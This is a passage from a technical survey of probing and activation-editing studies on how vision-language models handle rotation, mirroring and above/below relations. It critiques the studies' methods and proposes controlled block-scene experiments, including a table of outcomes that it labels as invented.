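In the same study, models controlled a simulated robot arm that could pick up, move, rotate and put down objects. In some tasks, they had to place an object or point one of its parts in a given direction. In others, they had to decide whether two cube shapes could fit together and, if so, join them.

All models attempted the same 48 tasks. The open models completed 9.4% on average when they chose one action at a time and 4.7% when they wrote code. The best open result was 22.9%, by Qwen3.5-27B. GPT-6 Astra completed 54.2% (26 tasks) with both methods, and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 25.0%. The standard error of GPT-6 Astra's result is about 7 points, but its lead over the open models is far too large to be due to chance.

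Each time an open model failed, the researchers looked for the first mistake it never recovered from. That mistake was a wrong rotation in 28.5% of cases and a wrong movement in 29.2%. Models may attempt one more often than the other, so these similar shares don't show that the two are equally difficult. Per action, 17 of the 18 models got movements right more often than rotations.

Probes could read the starting direction at least as well at the fatal rotation errors as at comparable correct rotations (42.3% against 32.6%). But no probe in any of the 18 models could read the direction after the rotation better than it could guess it from the starting direction alone or the text of the action alone. The models chose their rotations without a representation of the result that the probes could read. GPT-6 Astra's activations aren't public, so nobody outside OpenAI can check whether it does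 better because it has such a representation.

### An encoder that records rotation to within three degrees

Gopinath and colleagues report a seemingly far more favourable result. Their linear regressors recovered the angle of a rotated picture from the vision encoder's output with an average error below 3 degrees. They were testing a common explanation for models' trouble with orientation, that vision encoders lose the angle when they learn to match pictures with captions.

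The regressors had far more features than training examples. Each set of pictures for the two-image models contains 180 versions of one picture, of which 144 were used for training. For LLaVA-OneVision, the regressor received all 4 × 729 × 1,152 numbers that the encoder produces for each input. That is about 3.4 million features, or more than 23,000 per training example. A linear regressor with that many features can usually reproduce any 144 labels, so only its error on test pictures is informative.

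That test was easy, as noted earlier: about 96% of the test angles have a training angle just one degree away. The researchers used ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and its prediction for a new picture can be written as

prediction = *c*₁*y*₁ + *c*₂*y*₂ + … + *c*₁₄₄*y*₁₄₄

where the *y*s are the training labels and the *c*s depend on how similar the new picture's features are to those of each training picture. Pictures one degree apart are almost identical, so the regressor can succeed by interpolating between their labels. This requires only that the encoder's output change smoothly as the picture turns. A regressor on the raw pixels might do well too, and would make a useful baseline.

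The experiment refutes the claim that encoders discard the angle. If they did, copies of a picture rotated to different angles would give the same output, and no regressor could separate them. The experiment doesn't show that the model represents a rotation similarly across pictures, because each regressor used only one picture.

In another experiment, on models that accept only one image, Gopinath and colleagues pasted a round patch, such as a dog, onto a background and trained regressors on pictures where only the patch rotated. When the background rotated too, the average error rose above 80 degrees, close to random guessing. With the dog on a chessboard pattern, the error in LLaVA-1.5 rose from 1.1 to 96.5 degrees. Regressors trained on pictures where both parts rotated had errors of only 1 to 4 degrees on new backgrounds, but the patch was still the same. For blocks, the training scenes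 should therefore vary the camera and the table as well as the block, and the test should use new logos.

Gopinath and colleagues also suggest that models fail to use the angle because information about it is spread over so many features that it may be hard for the language model to use. To make the regressor mistake one angle for another, they had to replace at least 540,000 features with those from a different rotation for LLaVA-OneVision, and at least 128,000 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. But ridge regression tends to spread weight over many similar features, so the spread may come as much from the regressor as from the encoder. *SpatialProbe* read the direction an object faces from one averaged vector per object, even for objects the probe had never seen, so the information can't exist only in scattered form.

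The two studies are less contradictory than they appear from their numbers. *SpatialProbe* rotated objects in three dimensions, tested its probes on new objects and subtracted what could be determined from one picture alone. The other study rotated the whole image or a flat patch and used the same picture for training and testing, and the angle could be determined from the rotated picture alone. Both studies found orientation in the encoder's output, but neither found that the model could use this information to describe how far something had rotated.

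### Predicting text after a half-turn

The test by Wang and colleagues asks models what a string would look like upside down, and leaves no room for the "opposite" rule. The strings use six characters that turn into one another: b and q, d and p, 6 and 9. To find the answer, a model has to reverse the order and replace each character by its partner:

6b → q9

Six of the nine models read both the original and the rotated strings with at least 93% accuracy. When they saw only the original and had to predict the rotated version, no model scored above 6.14%. Telling the models to reverse the order and rotate each character didn't help.

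Some published errors show which part of the rotation a model got wrong. For "9dp6b", the correct answer is "q9dp6", but one model answered "b6pd9", which reverses the order of the characters without rotating them. A model could make the same error with a block structure by moving the blocks to their new places without turning them, so a test of group twists should score positions and headings separately.

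The six models that could also take plain text did no better without a picture, scoring at most 3.22%, so the images can't be the whole problem. But because plain text contains no letter shapes, the text version also depends on whether a model knows that an upside-down "b" looks like a "q".

Wang and colleagues then examined the activations of one model, Qwen3.5-VL-9B, while it predicted a rotated string. Of three other runs they compared, the closest match was one in which the model was given the rotated picture and a prompt that also mentioned rotation. But when they converted each layer's activation into scores for possible answers, the late layers favoured the original string. They suggest that the model partly forms the rotated result and then fails to output it.

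This comparison omits an important case, the original picture with the same kind of prompt. Both pictures contain short strings of the same six characters, so their activations may resemble each other regardless of what the model has worked out. To conclude that the model represents the result of the rotation, we would need the activations to be closer to those for the rotated picture than to those for the original. *SpatialProbe* addresses this by testing for the specific direction, and it found almost no update.

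### Turning the viewpoint in words

*How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) uses only text. Each problem describes someone in a room who turns left or right by a multiple of 90 degrees, sees an object, then turns again, for two to five turns in total. The model has to name the object in view after the last turn, or answer "unknown" if the person hasn't faced that way before. The observer turns instead of an object, but the model again has to combine a direction with a described angle.

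The researchers probed the last token of each line that describes a turn. In most layers, linear probes identified the direction and size of the turn with over 99% accuracy, unsurprisingly, since both appear as words in the line. The probes were much less accurate at identifying the direction the person faces afterwards. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, their accuracy on this rose over the first 20 of the 28 layers and then fell.

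A linear probe is at a disadvantage here, though, as it is with handedness and roles. If the activations recorded the old direction and the turn only separately, no linear probe could get every combination of the two right. Yang and colleagues report that nonlinear probes were more accurate and that their accuracy rose and fell in the same way. We would expect this if the model kept some of the information separate and the nonlinear probes combined it.

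To find out what happens in the later layers, Yang and colleagues reversed the direction of the last turn in the text. They then replaced each attention head's output, one head at a time, with its output for the reversed text. Only a few heads, mostly in layers 21 to 28, had much effect on the answer. One attends to all the candidate objects in the text, and others attend to the object the model then names. Another attends to the word "unknown", and disabling it reduced the share of "unknown" answers from 65.78% to 40.73%. They conclude that the model works out the viewpoint to some degree but fails to connect it with the object seen from there.

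The low scores of small models may partly reflect this preference for "unknown". If every angle is equally likely, a model that always answers "unknown" would be right about 48, 38, 31 and 25% of the time for two, three, four and five turns. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 53, 40, 33 and 26%, which is close to what we would see from a model that didn't track the turns at all.

Larger models did better, and some models improved a lot when they could write out their reasoning first. Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy rose from 69.98% when it had to answer at once to 96.55% with reasoning. Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy fell from 48.44% to 43.11%, perhaps because the researchers cut off its reasoning after 1,024 tokens.

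### Where the studies agree

All four studies found that the information needed at the start is available. *SpatialProbe* could read the direction an object faces, Gopinath and colleagues recovered the angle of a picture, the models of Wang and colleagues could mostly read the strings, and probes by Yang and colleagues identified each described turn. In all four, the models' immediate answers were much worse than this information would allow. The models therefore fail mainly at combining a starting state with a rotation, or at using the result, rather than at seeing the object or reading the instruction.

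*SpatialProbe* found almost no trace of the rotated state, while the other two studies of unseen results suggest that the models represent some of it but don't use it. *SpatialProbe* provides the strongest evidence of the three because it covers 18 models and controls for wording.

Models can answer some questions about half-turns correctly by using vocabulary. They gained 50.7 points on half-turns of objects once they had the starting direction. A language model can supply the opposite of "left" without any spatial reasoning, because it is a single word. Models almost never predicted how a string would look upside down, and no single word gives the answer for a string such as "9dp6b".

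Broader tests confirm that models' weakness on rotation is not limited to these questions. In *Spatial-IQ* (2026), accuracy on mental rotation by 90 degrees ranged from 3.5% for a GLM model to 40.1% for a Claude model. Accuracy on these questions was only weakly related to accuracy at counting the visible and hidden objects in the same scene, so a model that describes a stack of blocks correctly may still be unable to rotate it mentally. *Seeing Isn't Orienting* (Tasnim, Nichols and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on 33,656 orientation questions and reported that performance was 30% lower on rotations than on identifying an object's current pose.

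Training can narrow the gap. After Yang and colleagues retrained only 32 attention heads of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on text about turning viewpoints, its accuracy on such questions rose from 48.7% to 78.7%. Its score on a separate set of picture questions about rotation and perspective rose only from 44.8% to 48.4%, which suggests that most of what it learned was specific to the text task.

### The same test with a twisted block

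None of these studies used the word "twist" with toy blocks on a table, so we can only predict whether their results would carry over. Adapting the *SpatialProbe* test would take only a few changes. Each block would have an arrow on top to show its heading, and all rotations would be about the vertical axis. Clockwise quarter turns, anticlockwise quarter turns and half-turns would each occur equally often with every starting direction, so a model would need both the instruction and the picture to work out the answer.

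The matching "push" instructions serve as a positive control. If the probe reads the new position after a described push but not the new direction after a described twist, the method works and the model's difficulty is specific to twisting. If it reads neither, the probe or the choice of layer may be at fault.

Models that write out their reasoning need a separate test. After such a model writes "the arrow now points right", a probe on the following tokens can succeed by detecting the word "right". The researcher should therefore probe activations from tokens before the model first states a direction, and report separately how often the written reasoning gives the correct direction. The two results could be very different for Qwen3-VL-32B.

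## Testing mirror: what has been measured and how to run the missing experiment

Mirroring, like twisting, requires a model to combine a starting layout with a described change, but mirroring also reverses handedness. No published study appears to have probed whether a vision-language model works out that reversal from an instruction. In the block task, "mirror" is a builder's instruction to complete a symmetric arrangement, but most research on mirrors uses the word for flipping a whole image or for a reflective surface in the scene.

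### What counts as mirroring

When a builder says "mirror Nvidia with UPS", the Nvidia block stays where it is. The listener has to find the middle of the structure and put the UPS block the same distance from it on the other side. Flipping the image moves every block and the table, and turns the lettering backwards. A reflective surface adds a second image of a block without moving any block.

*When Depth Lies* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents 14,140 questions about photographs with reflective surfaces, such as whether an object is real or only a reflection. Some questions require a model to undo a reflection to work out where something is, but none asks it to mirror an arrangement.

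Some tests also confuse mirroring with half-turns. In *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model sees an upright card with characters on it and has to say what a toy monkey behind the card sees. The researchers call one kind of item "letter mirroring", but the correct answers are half-turns, such as "pou" for "nod". A left-right reflection of "nod" would look roughly like "bon", which is also what someone behind a see-through card would see. On a control task that asked only for the half-turn, 24 models averaged 26.1%, where guessing would score 25%. This score is evidence about how well the models rotate text rather than how well they reflect it.

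### Do models recognise a flipped picture?

In *On the Limitations of Vision-Language Models in Understanding Image Transforms*, Anis, Ali and Sarfraz (2025) tested CLIP and SigLIP, a similar family of caption-matching models. They altered photographs in 24 ways, including horizontal and vertical flips. The models picked the correct alteration from 27 descriptions in 2.8 to 3.6% of cases, compared with 3.7% for guessing. Given a caption that mentioned the alteration, they matched it to the altered picture rather than the original in only 41 to 47% of cases.

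A third test seems to contradict this, but caption length may explain its result. Given an altered picture and two captions, the CLIP models scored the longer caption, which mentioned the alteration, higher in over 98% of cases. But given that caption and both the original and altered pictures, they didn't match it to the altered one. Scoring both captions against the original picture would test whether the models favor the longer caption regardless of the picture.

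These averages are weak evidence about flips, because about 85% of the alterations changed colours or applied effects such as noise. A flipped photograph of a dog also looks like an ordinary photograph, so a model can recognise the flip only if the picture contains something that normally appears one way round, such as writing.

A low CLIP score can also hide information that the encoder has. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Readout Blindness*, report that CLIP scored 49.6% on a balanced set of left-right captions, where guessing would score 50%. They then left the encoder unchanged and replaced the score. Their method finds the image patches that best match each of the two nouns, averages the positions of those patches and calculates

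*D* = **e**·(**c**₁ − **c**₂)

Here **c**₁ and **c**₂ are the average positions for the first and second noun, and **e** points in the direction the caption names. *D* is positive when the objects are arranged as the caption describes. This method needs no training and did substantially better than CLIP's own score. Flipping the picture reverses the sign of *D* for left-right captions, so features that give the correct sign for both the picture and its flip must differ between the two.

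Telling a mirrored arrangement from a rotated one is harder, because both can change the position of every object. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* tested this in four families of vision encoders, including CLIP, with 20,000 pairs of pictures per dataset. The researchers averaged the patch vectors at each layer and trained a small nonlinear network to classify the second picture as the same arrangement from another angle or its mirror image. For fruit on a table, and for block figures seen from the same height, the network did best with vectors from early and middle layers, and most encoders lost the information towards the last layer. When the camera's height could also change freely, the network could tell block figures from their mirror images only with vectors from around layers 18 and 19 of the largest DINOv3 encoder.

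This is the closest existing probe for handedness in block scenes. Some encoders evidently compute handedness, but a vision-language model that uses only the encoder's last layer may receive little of that information. The experiment involved no language, so it can't show what a model does with the word "mirror".

Results for models that generate answers are mostly old. *KiVA* (Yiu, Qraitem and colleagues, 2024) showed models an object before and after a change and asked them to apply the same change to another object. Even GPT-4V and o1 did worse than three-year-olds on reflections. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025) tested Veo 2 and Veo 3 on reflections from the same set, and both scored below the one in three expected from guessing. *RotBench* (2025) tested newer models on rotated photographs but not on flipped ones. None of these tests covers the leading models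 of late 2026.

### Completing a symmetric pattern

Veo 3 was much better at completing a pattern symmetrically, which is closer to what a builder means by "mirror". But its success rate differed between the best and worst prompt wordings by 40 percentage points for shapes such as hearts and by 64 points for random patterns. A probing study should therefore use several wordings of the same mirroring instruction.

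*Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World* (2026) tested how a vision model, given no instruction, fills in a dot hidden from a symmetric arrangement. When the researchers moved the dot's visible counterpart up or down by 6 or 12 pixels, the filled-in dot moved with it. The response was weaker when they removed the counterpart or disrupted the symmetry of the other dots, so the model was using more than the immediate surroundings of the gap.

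Moving the counterpart parallel to the mirror line only shows that the model matches its height. A stricter test would move the counterpart towards the line, because the filled-in dot should then move in the opposite direction, also towards the line.

Some papers also provide ready-made questions about symmetry. *SPHINX* (2025) includes questions about which missing tile would restore a pattern's symmetry, including symmetry about diagonal lines. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) has questions about whether a block object's silhouette is symmetric. *OPLD* (2026) includes a Tetris-like puzzle with the instruction "mirror horizontally, then translate 2 left", but the puzzle's shape has no labelled parts that a probe could track.

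### Mirroring the position code

A vision encoder attaches a position code to each patch, which records the patch's row and column. In November 2026, *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* reported what happens when researchers mirror this code and leave every pixel unchanged. For a grid with *W* columns numbered from 0, the edit is

*w* → *W* − 1 − *w*

In a grid of 24 columns, a patch in column 2 gets the number 21. Apart from the position code, the encoder processes a patch in almost the same way wherever it is, so the edit should act much like a real flip.

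On 383 left-right questions about photographs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers after the edit matched its answers for an actually flipped image 93.2% of the time. The match rate was 89.6% for Qwen3-VL-4B and 84.3% for InternVL3-2B. Without the edit, the three models' match rates were only 6 to 20%.

The table covers questions that a model answered correctly for both the original and the flipped image. It shows how often the answer changed.

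| Edit | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-4B | InternVL3-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columns mirrored, left-right questions | 95.4% | 93.9% | 88.5% |
| Columns mirrored, up-down questions | 5.1% | 3.1% | 7.8% |
| Rows mirrored, up-down questions | 51.4% | 51.5% | 69.8% |
| Columns mirrored in the language model's own position code, left-right questions | 0.3% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Columns shifted by half the grid, left-right questions | 80.4% | 77.6% | 84.0% |
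| Columns shuffled, order of the two objects reversed | 62.2% | 44.6% | 69.6% |
| Columns shuffled, order of the two objects kept | 31.2% | 16.6% | 43.5% |

The encoder's column code therefore has a large influence on left-right answers. The result for height is less clear. The answer changed in about half of the cases, which would also happen if the edit destroyed the height information and the model guessed between the two possible answers.

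The last two rows cover only the questions where the researchers could locate both objects, and they show that disruption also affects left-right answers. Shuffles that kept the two objects in the same order still changed 17 to 44% of the answers. A set of photographs with four possible answers (left, right, on and under) provides better evidence of direction. On this set, mirroring the columns changed 72 to 95% of the left-right answers to the opposite side. For most shuffles in the Qwen models, changed answers moved to the opposite side less often than they would have if chosen at random from the other three options.

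The researchers state that their measurements don't show whether the internal representation is mirrored. For example, the half-grid shift changed most of the answers, but it isn't a mirroring because it swaps the left and right halves of the grid while keeping the order within each half. Questions about two objects can't reliably distinguish this shift from a mirroring, because two positions have no handedness.

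One of the study's side experiments provides some evidence for a mirrored layout. When the models read single printed words after the columns were mirrored, 32 to 34% of their readings began with the word's last letters in reverse order, compared with 3 to 4% for a control word. A half-grid shift would instead put the second half of the word first. But the models read none of the words correctly, so the edit also damages fine detail.

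None of this tests the verb "mirror", because the researchers did the mirroring themselves. To test the verb, the model has to work out the mirrored layout from words.

### Scenes and instructions for the missing experiment

In the proposed experiment, a red, a green and a blue cube stand on the left half of a table, and a white stripe runs from front to back along the middle, at *x* = 0. Colours work better than logos because a plain cube that stands square to the table looks the same after it is mirrored, given a half-turn or shifted. The cubes occupy three of four spots, at *x* = −3 or −1 and *y* = −1 or 1, measured in block lengths. They can be arranged in 24 ways, 12 for each handedness.

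The text describes one of three operations on the three cubes together: mirroring them in the stripe, giving them a half-turn about the centre of the table, or shifting them four block lengths to the right. All three move the cubes to the right half, but to different spots:

| Start | Mirroring | Half-turn | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−3, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | (1, 1) |
| (−1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (3, 1) |
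| (−3, −1) | (3, −1) | (3, 1) | (1, −1) |
| (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | (3, −1) |

If every arrangement occurs equally often with every operation, the operation alone predicts a cube's final spot in 25% of cases and the starting picture alone in 33%, so the model has to combine them to do better. The shift also helps detect a model that treats "mirror" as "put to the right of", because that model would put the cubes in the right half but in the wrong order. Numbered dots mark the four spots on the right so the model can answer with a number, and the order of the numbers changes from scene to scene.

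A model could still succeed by replacing the word "left" with "right" and keeping everything else. A second set of scenes with a diagonal stripe would reveal this shortcut. When the stripe runs from front left to back right, a cube three block lengths to the left of the centre should end up three block lengths in front of it.

### Two probes and a control

The position probe reads each cube's name token in a question that follows the instruction. It is trained on scenes with cubes on both halves of the table, labeled with the cubes' visible positions. The training text describes operations only on a yellow cube that stands apart from the others, so the probe never learns what "mirror" does to the cubes it reads. *SpatialProbe* also limited the operations in its training text to a separate object, but it didn't include reflections.

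The researcher can select test scenes and subtract the bystander control in the same way, but a scene counts as a success only if the probe gets all three final spots right.

The handedness probe reads the last name token in a question that names all three cubes. It must be nonlinear because a linear probe can miss handedness. A nonlinear probe may calculate handedness itself from the cubes' positions, but that is acceptable here because it can't learn from its training what mirroring does. The probe succeeds on a scene if its reading reverses after the mirroring and stays the same after the half-turn and the shift. The researcher again subtracts how often this pattern occurs when the operations act on the yellow cube.

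The position-code edit can be used to check the handedness probe before using any instruction. With all three cubes in the left half of the picture, mirroring the columns should reverse the probe's output, while a half-grid shift should leave it unchanged. This result would also be good evidence that mirroring the code mirrors the internal layout, which the November study did not settle.

### Editing the starting position

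To test whether the model's answer depends on the position it encodes, the researcher edits the encoded starting position and checks the answer. Suppose the red cube starts at (−3, 1). The researcher takes the average activation for cubes at *x* = −1, subtracts the average for cubes at *x* = −3, and adds the difference to the activations of the cube's image tokens. These tokens come before the instruction, so they can only encode where the cube starts.

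If the model mirrors the edited position, its answer should change from (3, 1) to (1, 1). If the instruction is a shift, the same edit should change the answer from (1, 1) to (3, 1). An edit that only made one answer more likely couldn't produce both changes.

The edit also needs controls. Wang and Xu compared their edits with two controls of the same size, one along the wrong axis and one in the correct direction but at a word that didn't name the object. Neither control changed the rate of intended answers by more than 3 percentage points in any of the ten models. A block study could use both controls, and should first confirm that its main edit changes the answer when the text describes no operation.

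In a further test, the researcher takes the activations at the red cube's name token from a run with the shift and inserts them into a run with the mirroring. If the answer changes to the shifted spot, the model uses the result encoded at that token.

### What each outcome would mean

All numbers in this table are invented. The first four columns are in percentage points above the bystander control. The edit column shows how much more often the answer moves to the predicted spot than it does after the control edits.

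| Shift | Half-turn | Mirroring | Handedness | Edit | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 35 | 38 | 36 | 30 | The model works out the reflection from the position it encodes, and its answer depends on that position |
| 40 | 35 | 38 | 36 | 1 | The reflection is decodable, but there is no evidence that the answer depends on the edited position |
| 40 | 35 | 3 | 34 | 2 | The model reverses the arrangement but puts it in the wrong place, perhaps by mirroring it in its own middle |
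| 40 | 35 | 2 | 1 | 2 | The difficulty is specific to mirroring |
| 40 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | The model can update positions after a simple movement, but not after a half-turn or a mirroring |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Even the shift failed, so the experiment shows nothing about "mirror" |

With 400 independent scenes, the standard error of a difference between two shares is at most about 3.5 points, so scores of 1 to 3 points would be indistinguishable from zero.

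If only the mirroring fails, the model may not know the verb or may be unable to carry out a reflection. To separate these explanations, the researcher can replace "mirror" with an instruction to move each cube straight across the stripe, to the same distance on the other side. If the score rises, the problem was the verb. If the probe's wrong readings are mostly the shifted spots, the model treats "mirror" as "put to the right of".

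The fifth row is the most likely outcome for current open models, because in *SpatialProbe* describing a movement changed the encoded position in only a minority of scenes, and describing a rotation changed almost nothing. This prediction is uncertain because those rotations turned single objects, while this half-turn also moves the cubes across the table.

If a model passes with the stripe, the next test uses the builder's own wording. An arch in the middle of the table replaces the stripe, and the instruction becomes "mirror the red block with the yellow one". The red cube stays in place, and the model has to infer the mirror line from the structure. Handedness no longer applies because the instruction places only one block, but the position probe can still distinguish the mirrored spot from the shifted one. If the score drops when the arch replaces the stripe, the model can reflect a position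 but has trouble finding the axis. Bisk and colleagues identified finding the axis as part of what "mirror" implies.

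## Judging competence: when a successful probe misleads, and how to find out

A probe can score well, and an edit along the direction it finds can improve the model's answers, even when the model does not use the picture. Liao and colleagues found such a case in June 2026 by repeating their experiments with a plain grey image. This blank-image test takes little extra work, and a probing study of "mirror" or "twist" would need it too.

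### Above and below, with and without the picture

The questions come from ViewSpatial-Bench, a public set of photographs, and ask where one object is relative to another from the camera's perspective. Liao and colleagues used 518 questions about left and right, 376 about above and below, and 153 about front and back. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had to choose between two opposite answers for each, so guessing would score 50%.

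Above and below looked like a clear case of hidden knowledge. A probe at the answer token predicted the correct answer 94% of the time, but the model itself was right only 59% of the time. The researchers then tried to amplify what the probe had found. They picked 64 neurons, mostly in layers 20 to 24, whose activity best separated "above" from "below", and added this vector to the model's activations:

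γ(*s*₁*a*₁ + *s*₂*a*₂ + … + *s*₆₄*a*₆₄)**d**

Each *a* is the activity of one neuron, and each *s* is +1 or −1, depending on which answer that neuron supports. The vector **d** points from "below" to "above", and γ sets the strength of the edit. The edit pushes the model further towards the answer these neurons already support, so it doesn't require the correct answer. At γ = 2, accuracy rose from 59% to 79%. Accuracy on left and right barely changed, and the same edit in early layers had no effect.

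With a grey image in place of the photograph, the model scored 60%, and the amplification added 19 percentage points, compared with the 21 it added with the photograph. So neither the answers nor the improvement depended on what the photograph showed.

The table gives the model's accuracy without amplification. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for the two possible answers. The mismatched picture is a real photograph from another question about the same axis.

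| | Left/right | Above/below | Front/back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct picture | 82.4% | 58.5% | 31.4% |
| Grey picture | 49.4% | 59.6% | 45.1% |
| Correct picture, balanced | 82.6% | 69.8% | 31.6% |
| Grey picture, balanced | 50.7% | 70.3% | 46.3% |
| Mismatched picture, balanced | 50.7% | 68.6% | 45.7% |
| Verdict | grounded | prior | inverted |

Liao and colleagues call an axis grounded if the model scores well with the picture and falls to chance without it. They call it a prior if the picture makes no difference, because the answers must then come from the question and the model's biases. An axis is inverted if the model scores below chance with the picture and roughly at chance without it, which means the model uses information from the picture but interprets it wrongly.

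A model might behave oddly when given a grey rectangle simply because the input is unusual. But the mismatched photographs, which are ordinary pictures of other scenes, led to the same three verdicts, so the unusual input doesn't explain them. The researchers also tried black images, noise and photographs with scrambled patches. Scrambling lowered balanced accuracy on "above" and "below" to 60.5%, which fits the verdict of "prior" less well than the other results do.

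### What the probe may have been reading

Liao and colleagues attribute the result for "above" and "below" to the model's tendency to answer "above". With the photographs, the model was right on about 99% of the questions whose answer was "above" and 40% of those whose answer was "below". They think the probe scored 94% because it detected this tendency.

A fixed habit can't be the whole explanation, because a model that always answered "above" would have a balanced accuracy of 50%, and this one had 70% with a grey picture. The published figures imply that it answered "below" to about 42% of the questions where that was correct and only about 2% of those where it was wrong. Without a picture, it could only have told these questions apart by their wording. If a question is about a rug and a table, for example, the answer is easy to guess. Amplification raised balanced accuracy with the grey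 picture by another 12 points, to about 82%, so most of the answers seem to be predictable from the names of the objects.

The researchers used the grey picture to test the model's answers and the amplification, but not the probe. If the probe still scored 94% with grey pictures, its accuracy would come from the wording. If its score fell, the activations would contain information from the photograph that the model doesn't use. Ma and colleagues did run this check, and their probe's accuracy fell below chance.

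### Inverted depth, or a disagreement about "front"?

The inverted verdict also has more than one possible explanation. "In front" can mean nearer to the camera or further ahead in the direction the camera faces. If the benchmark's labels use one meaning and the model uses the other, a model that judges depth perfectly will score 0%.

Liao and colleagues replaced "front" and "back" with "closer" and "farther", but accuracy was still only 33%. If they derived the new answers from the old labels, though, a reversed convention would have carried over. Other results are consistent with the model and the labels using different conventions. On other sets of photographs, the same model scored 99.5% on front and behind for nearby objects and 72.8% on which object is closer to the camera. In Qwen3-VL-8B, an edit that reversed the depth signal raised accuracy from 21% to 77%, about what reversing every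 answer would give. The researchers also suspect a conflict of conventions. Asking a few people the same questions would show whether the labels match ordinary usage.

### Fourteen models

The behavioural tests covered 14 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. On left and right, 11 models had balanced accuracies between 66% and 88%, and the other three were at chance. On front and back, no model scored clearly above chance, and six scored below 40%. Within the InternVL3 family, accuracy on front and back fell from 38% to 31% to 28% as the models got larger. If the front and back labels were reversed, better depth perception would produce the same trend.

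Liao and colleagues report that the picture made little difference in any capable model for questions about above and below. Yet Qwen3-VL-8B had a balanced accuracy of 94.6% on these questions. If it did about as well without the picture, the wording is almost enough to answer them. The blank-image test then can't show whether the model also uses the picture, because when the wording and the picture point to the same answer, either can replace the other. It is safer to conclude that Qwen2.5-VL-7B makes little use of the picture, because it missed 60% of the "below" questions even though the photographs showed the answer.

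### Why other studies find that models see above and below

Other experiments seem to contradict the verdict on above and below. Cui and colleagues found that Qwen2-VL-7B answered such questions about coloured squares almost perfectly, and that exchanging strips of image tokens changed its answers. In *SpatialProbe*, editing the encoder's output changed answers about which of two cubes was above the other. The tasks differ in ways that explain much of the conflict:

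| Pictures | Answer the model gives | Correct picture | Without the right picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs from ViewSpatial-Bench | "above" or "below" | 69.8% | 68.6% |
| One object on or under another (What'sUp) | "on" or "under" | 99.5% | 47.6% |
| Real scenes, height of objects (3DSRBench) | which object is higher | 56.1% | 54.1% |
| Three coloured squares | a colour | 99–100% | not reported |

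The first three rows show Liao and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with the results for mismatched pictures in the last column. The second row shows that this model can use a picture to judge a vertical relation. The wording of those questions doesn't hint at the answer, and the arrangement is easy to see because the objects touch.

Balanced wording alone isn't enough, though. In the third row, the wording barely helps predict the answer, and the model still gained almost nothing from the picture. Those questions are about height in the real scene, which can differ from height in the image, as it does in block scenes with towers.

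The squares also differ in their answer format. The answer is a colour, so a preference for the word "above" can't help a model answer correctly. Cui and colleagues report 100% for "above" and 99% for "below" on the squares, so neither direction alone accounts for the result.

Studies also differ in which questions they include. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* tested its edits on questions that the models had answered correctly for both a picture and its flipped version. A model that relies on the wording gives the same answer for both, so it gets one of them wrong. This selection therefore excludes the questions where Liao and colleagues found that the picture made no difference.

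These results are compatible. The models can use the picture to judge above and below in simple scenes, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B doesn't do so in cluttered photographs where the object names suggest an answer. This weakens the evidence from Cui and colleagues' amplification experiment. In photographs, they gained more from amplifying their probes' directions than from amplifying random ones, but the amplification could still be strengthening what the model guesses from the object names. Repeating the experiment with grey pictures would show whether it is.

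### Running the test on block scenes

With generated blocks, a researcher can remove the clues in the wording from the start. Each pair of blocks should appear equally often in each relation, with each block named first equally often. The wording of "Is UPS above or below Nvidia?" then gives no clue to the answer, whatever a model has learned about the logos.

Balanced labels matter even without a trained probe. In the ViewSpatial questions, "below" is the answer 69% of the time. A model that always answered "above" would score 31% and seem to be inverted, while one that always answered "below" would score 69% and seem fairly competent. Neither would be using the image, and balanced accuracy gives both models 50%. Balancing the labels for each pair of blocks also removes the information in the blocks' names, which balanced accuracy does not.

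The researcher then asks every question with at least three pictures: the correct one, a plain grey one of the same size, and one showing the same blocks in the opposite arrangement. A model that uses the picture should give opposite answers for the two arrangements. This makes the opposite arrangement more informative than an unrelated photograph, which should only reduce accuracy to chance.

A grey picture removes too much in the "mirror" experiment, because the answer is the number of a dot on the table and without the dots the model has nothing to choose from. A better blank shows the table, the stripe and the dots, but no cubes. If the scenes are balanced, a model that guesses then scores 25%. For a described quarter turn, the researcher can remove the arrow from the block and leave everything else in place.

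*Seeing without Looking* (2026) removes information more gently, by blacking out half, three quarters or all of the image, mixing it with increasing amounts of noise, or covering or replacing only the object in the question. For block scenes, covering one block is the most useful method. If a model gives the same answer about UPS when a black box hides the UPS block, it probably isn't using that part of the image. Blacking out the top half would mostly hide distant and raised blocks, so it would affect some relations more than others.

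The same pictures can test the probe and the edits. A probe trained on normal scenes should fall to chance on grey ones. If an edit at the answer token improves accuracy just as much with a grey picture, it is acting on the choice of answer. An edit to the image tokens supplies information about position, so it could properly change the answer even when the picture is grey. Reversing the question is a better test for these edits. Suppose the edit is meant to place the UPS block above the Nvidia block. The model should answer "above" when asked where UPS is and "below" when asked where Nvidia is. An edit that only favoured the word "above" would make the second answer wrong.

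The text must not describe the layout either, since models can learn spatial reasoning from text alone. In *More Than Seeing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models on identical text, one with images and one with meaningless padding in their place. Both kinds improved with size and training on spatial problems posed in words. A model that has never seen a picture could therefore answer a question that mentions where the blocks stand.

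With 153 questions, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about four percentage points, so the 45% accuracy on front and back with blank grey pictures is compatible with guessing. To conclude that a model answers questions about an axis from a prior rather than from the picture, a researcher needs enough scenes to rule out a meaningful difference in accuracy between the correct picture and the blank one.

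### When the activations hold the answer and the model doesn't give it

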